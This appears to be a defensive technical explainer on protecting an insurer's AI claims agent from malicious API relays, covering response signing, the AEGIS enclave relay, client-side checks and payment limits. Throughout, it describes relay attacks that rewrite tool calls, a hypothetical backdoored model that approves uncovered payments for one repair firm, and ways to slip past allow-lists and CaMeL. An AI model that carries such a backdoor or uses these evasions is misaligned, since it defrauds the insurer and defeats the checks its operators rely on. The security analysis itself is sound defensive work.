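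Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason for stopping and a random value chosen by the client. Including the model's name would expose the swap from Astra to Luna if the developer reported the name honestly.

A provider could adopt sign-c alone, since it would need one key pair and could send the signature in one extra header. Luo and colleagues say a single user could too, but a user gets no protection until the provider signs, and even a large insurer may have little influence over that decision.

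### How AEGIS keeps the operator out of its own relay

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, a system that needs no help from the model provider. AEGIS puts the part of the relay that handles readable messages inside an enclave, an area of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The relay's operator controls the server but can't read or change the enclave's memory.

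The insurer also has to know which program is running in the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs a document that contains it. This signed document is the attestation, which AEGIS uses in five steps.

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, with a signed record in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
2. The insurer reviews the code, builds the program from it and stores the expected measurement, $m^*$.
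3. At the start of a session, a local program on the insurer's side sends the enclave a fresh random number, $n$. The enclave returns an attestation that contains its measurement, that number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
4. The local program checks all three and sends the prompt only if they are correct.
5. The enclave forwards the prompt to the model provider without changing it, and returns the reply in the same way.

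If $m_\rho$, $n_\rho$ and $h_\rho$ are the values in the attestation, the check in step 4 is

$$m_\rho = m^*, \qquad n_\rho = n, \qquad h_\rho = H(\text{certificate})$$

The first equation identifies the program, the second rules out an old attestation, and the third ties the attestation to the connection that will carry the prompt. The client needs to check all three before it sends the prompt. Some existing attested relays let the client verify the enclave only afterwards, which is too late to protect a prompt that contains, for example, a family's medical history.

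The rest of the relay stays outside the enclave, where the operator chooses an account with the provider and calculates the bill. The operator can only select a destination from a list built into the measured program, so it can't redirect a prompt to its own server. In one test, the operator's software named a different model from the client's, and the enclave still forwarded the original request. This relay therefore couldn't secretly request Luna when the insurer had asked for Astra.

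The tests covered four attacks: changing a tool call, swapping a software package, making a change that waits for a trigger, and copying secrets. All four succeeded against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. The enclave also handled 100 requests to each of three providers without a failure.

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code added 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. An insurer that sends photographs of damage would see longer delays than one that sends only letters, but even 183 milliseconds is short compared with a reply that takes several seconds.

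People use relays partly because they convert between providers' formats. AEGIS keeps each provider's own format, so the insurer would have to write software for each one it uses.

### What an AEGIS client still has to trust

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* assumes that the provider and its model are honest. It also assumes that the hardware works as promised, that certificate authorities don't issue false certificates, and that whoever reviews the source code notices anything malicious.

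The review is feasible because the trusted part of the relay has only 851 lines of code. By a broader count it has 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the closest open alternative. In a small trial, two AI coding agents looked for ten separate faults planted in the code. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. Ten out of ten is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and an operator who wanted to deceive reviewers would probably hide a fault more carefully.

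Published attacks have broken the hardware assumption on several platforms. The paper cites three of them. A 2015 attack inferred secrets from the order in which a protected program used its memory, and a 2018 attack exploited operations that the processor had started too early and then discarded. A 2024 attack undid some of a protected program's changes to memory, but on a different platform from the AEGIS prototype, which runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype's tests don't cover physical attacks or leaks through the processor's behaviour. Before relying on an enclave, an insurer should therefore look for newer attacks on that exact hardware and check that the host has installed the fixes.

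Customers of an attested service can also lose data when nobody has broken the hardware. The intrusion at Phala happened at a company that sold attested inference, and the one at NEAR AI used a flaw in the software that ran the models. Attestation identifies a program, but the program may have flaws that a reviewer missed. AEGIS's enclave contains little code, which reduces this risk for the relay but not for the provider's much larger systems.

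The relay operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Models often send a reply a few characters at a time, so the sizes can reveal the length of each token, and researchers have reconstructed text from such lengths. AEGIS doesn't disguise these lengths, and a relay operator is well placed to try reconstructing text from them because it can send its own prompts through the same system and learn which sizes correspond to which text.

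The operator may also be able to read prompts through its accounts with the provider. AEGIS sends each prompt through an account that the operator owns, and the enclave cannot stop the provider from storing prompts and showing them to the account holder. Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and could see the sessions of strangers who used it. An insurer would want the provider's storage switched off and evidence of that setting from the provider, not just from the operator.

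### Three checks a client can run alone

An insurer that has neither signed replies nor an attested relay can still examine tool calls on its own machine. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports Liu and colleagues' tests of three such defences.

**A policy gate** blocks commands that fetch from unlisted internet domains or install unlisted software packages. **Anomaly screening** scores each call for suspicious features, such as risky commands or unusually random text. **An append-only log** records requests, replies and the relay's address in a file that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

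| Defence | Inserted commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Triggered attacks caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly screening, stricter threshold | 43.5% | almost none | not given | at most 1% |

These figures come from artificial examples that Liu and colleagues generated, not from attacks by real relays. The gate scored perfectly on 500 inserted commands and 500 swapped packages, all of the kinds its rules forbid. Its false alarms were all legitimate downloads from domains missing from the list, and the client could add those domains.

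An attacker who knows about the gate can evade it by putting the malicious code on a permitted domain, or by saving a script on the client's machine and having a later, harmless-looking command run it. In a simple test of these methods, every sample got through. The list of packages also matters, because a swapped package can come from the same trusted site as the real one. Liu and colleagues' paper in one place describes the gate as checking only domains, which would miss the swap.

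An allow-list did much worse in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where it blocked fewer than half of the malicious calls. These included deliberate bugs and the theft of private data, which don't necessarily need an unlisted domain or package. The two results are compatible, but the result from Fu and colleagues is probably the better guide to an attacker with varied aims.

Content checks do poorly against subtle changes. Luo and colleagues tested several on their altered code, allowing each to flag 5% of harmless cases. The best, which looked for improbable text, caught 30% of the changes in the programming exercises and 9% in the Django fixes. A rule-based policy caught none, because the relay had written valid, ordinary code.

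They also tested CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions. It reduced the relay's success rate on AgentDojo from 74.6% to about 15%, but the rate rose to 50.1% when the relay put its malicious action in the program code that CaMeL executes. With CaMeL, the agent completed 37.9% of its tasks, less than half the rate without it.

The log lets the insurer work out afterwards which claims passed through a bad relay, but it doesn't prevent attacks. An entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so 200,000 calls a year would need roughly 250 megabytes. The insurer has to keep the log where the relay can't reach it, and remove passwords and keys before writing each entry so that nobody can steal them from the log.

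A check also has to block the call when the check itself breaks. Claude Code can run a client's own program before each tool call, but if that program crashes or takes too long, the call goes ahead under the normal permission rules. If the agent approves its own actions, the call runs. The insurer should test the check by sending it a call it should reject, since a mistyped file path can disable it without warning.

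### Why a valid signature does not make an answer honest

Suppose the claims assistant has the repair-firm backdoor. When it reads a letter that mentions the firm, it makes a tool call requesting a payment that the policy doesn't cover. The developer's gateway signs the call, and the insurer's shim confirms that the signature is valid. sign-c has worked correctly, because the call did come from the developer's server and nobody changed it.

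A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this tool call. If the developer has kept the key safe, the call came from the developer. The signature doesn't show that an honest model would have made the same call, or even that the model made it, because the developer's software could have changed the reply before signing it. The signature is also valid if the call was caused by a hidden system prompt or by an instruction that a policyholder concealed in an invoice.

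AEGIS has the same limit and would deliver the backdoored answer to the insurer unchanged. Both papers exclude a malicious provider from their threat models, so the failure isn't a flaw in either design. It would become a problem if the insurer took "verified" on its screen to mean "correct" and stopped checking payments.

Signatures do make a developer's sabotage somewhat riskier. Without them, a developer accused of a bad answer can suggest that the relay altered it. With a signed reply, the insurer can show an auditor or a court that the answer left the developer's server in that form. This raises $p$ in the earlier inequality $pC > G$, where $p$ is the chance that someone discovers the sabotage and attributes it to the developer. The effect is small if the bad answers look like ordinary mistakes, because a signature on a poor valuation doesn't show that the error was deliberate.

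### Limits on what a tool call can do

A limit in the insurer's own software applies to every tool call, whether a relay changed it or the model wrote it that way. Wu and colleagues advise clients to reject calls that break the permissions in the request, and to inspect each call's tool, arguments and destination before running it. The insurer can also design its tools so that a bad call can do less damage.

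The burst-pipe payment contains an account number, a claim number and an amount. The insurer could remove the account number from the tool and have its own software look up the policyholder's account. A relay then couldn't redirect the money by changing the call. The account number would also never need to leave the insurer, so neither the relay nor the host could copy it.

The insurer's software can calculate the amount as well. If $v$ is the invoice, $e$ the excess and $m$ the amount the model requests, the software pays without human approval only if

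$$m = v - e \quad\text{and}\quad m < €3{,}000$$

With an invoice of €2,450 and an excess of €300, a request for €2,150 passes and one for €1,905 fails. The value of $v$ must come from a source other than the model, such as the handler who opened the invoice. If the model supplied it, a malicious developer could make the model output a false invoice total that matches the false payment.

Checking the arithmetic can't show whether the policy covers the damage. A backdoor that approves one firm's claims would still produce payments of the right sum to the right account. The insurer can limit the loss without knowing the trigger, for instance by requiring human approval once unattended payments for any one repair firm reach €10,000 in a month. Each unattended payment is below €3,000, so a fraudster who submitted claims near that limit would get four through, worth almost €12,000, before the firm's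 next claim reached a person. This cap would be much less effective against a trigger that isn't tied to a firm, such as a writing style, because the fraudster could spread the claims across many firms.

These rules have to run in ordinary software on the insurer's side. A second model is a poor substitute because a relay that carries its result can change that result, and a model from the same developer may have the same backdoor as the first.

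Limits are harder to write for programming agents because a harmful edit can look just like the agent's assigned work. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the model correctly made a web page treat a user's text as plain text. The relay replaced one function name so that the page would run any code hidden in that text. Claude Code applied the altered edit, and all the public tests passed. A rule restricting the agent to project files and approved packages would have allowed it. sign-c rejected the edit because the relay had made it, but would have accepted the same edit from a backdoored model. A separate security test that feeds the page hidden code and checks that it doesn't run would catch the fault in either case.
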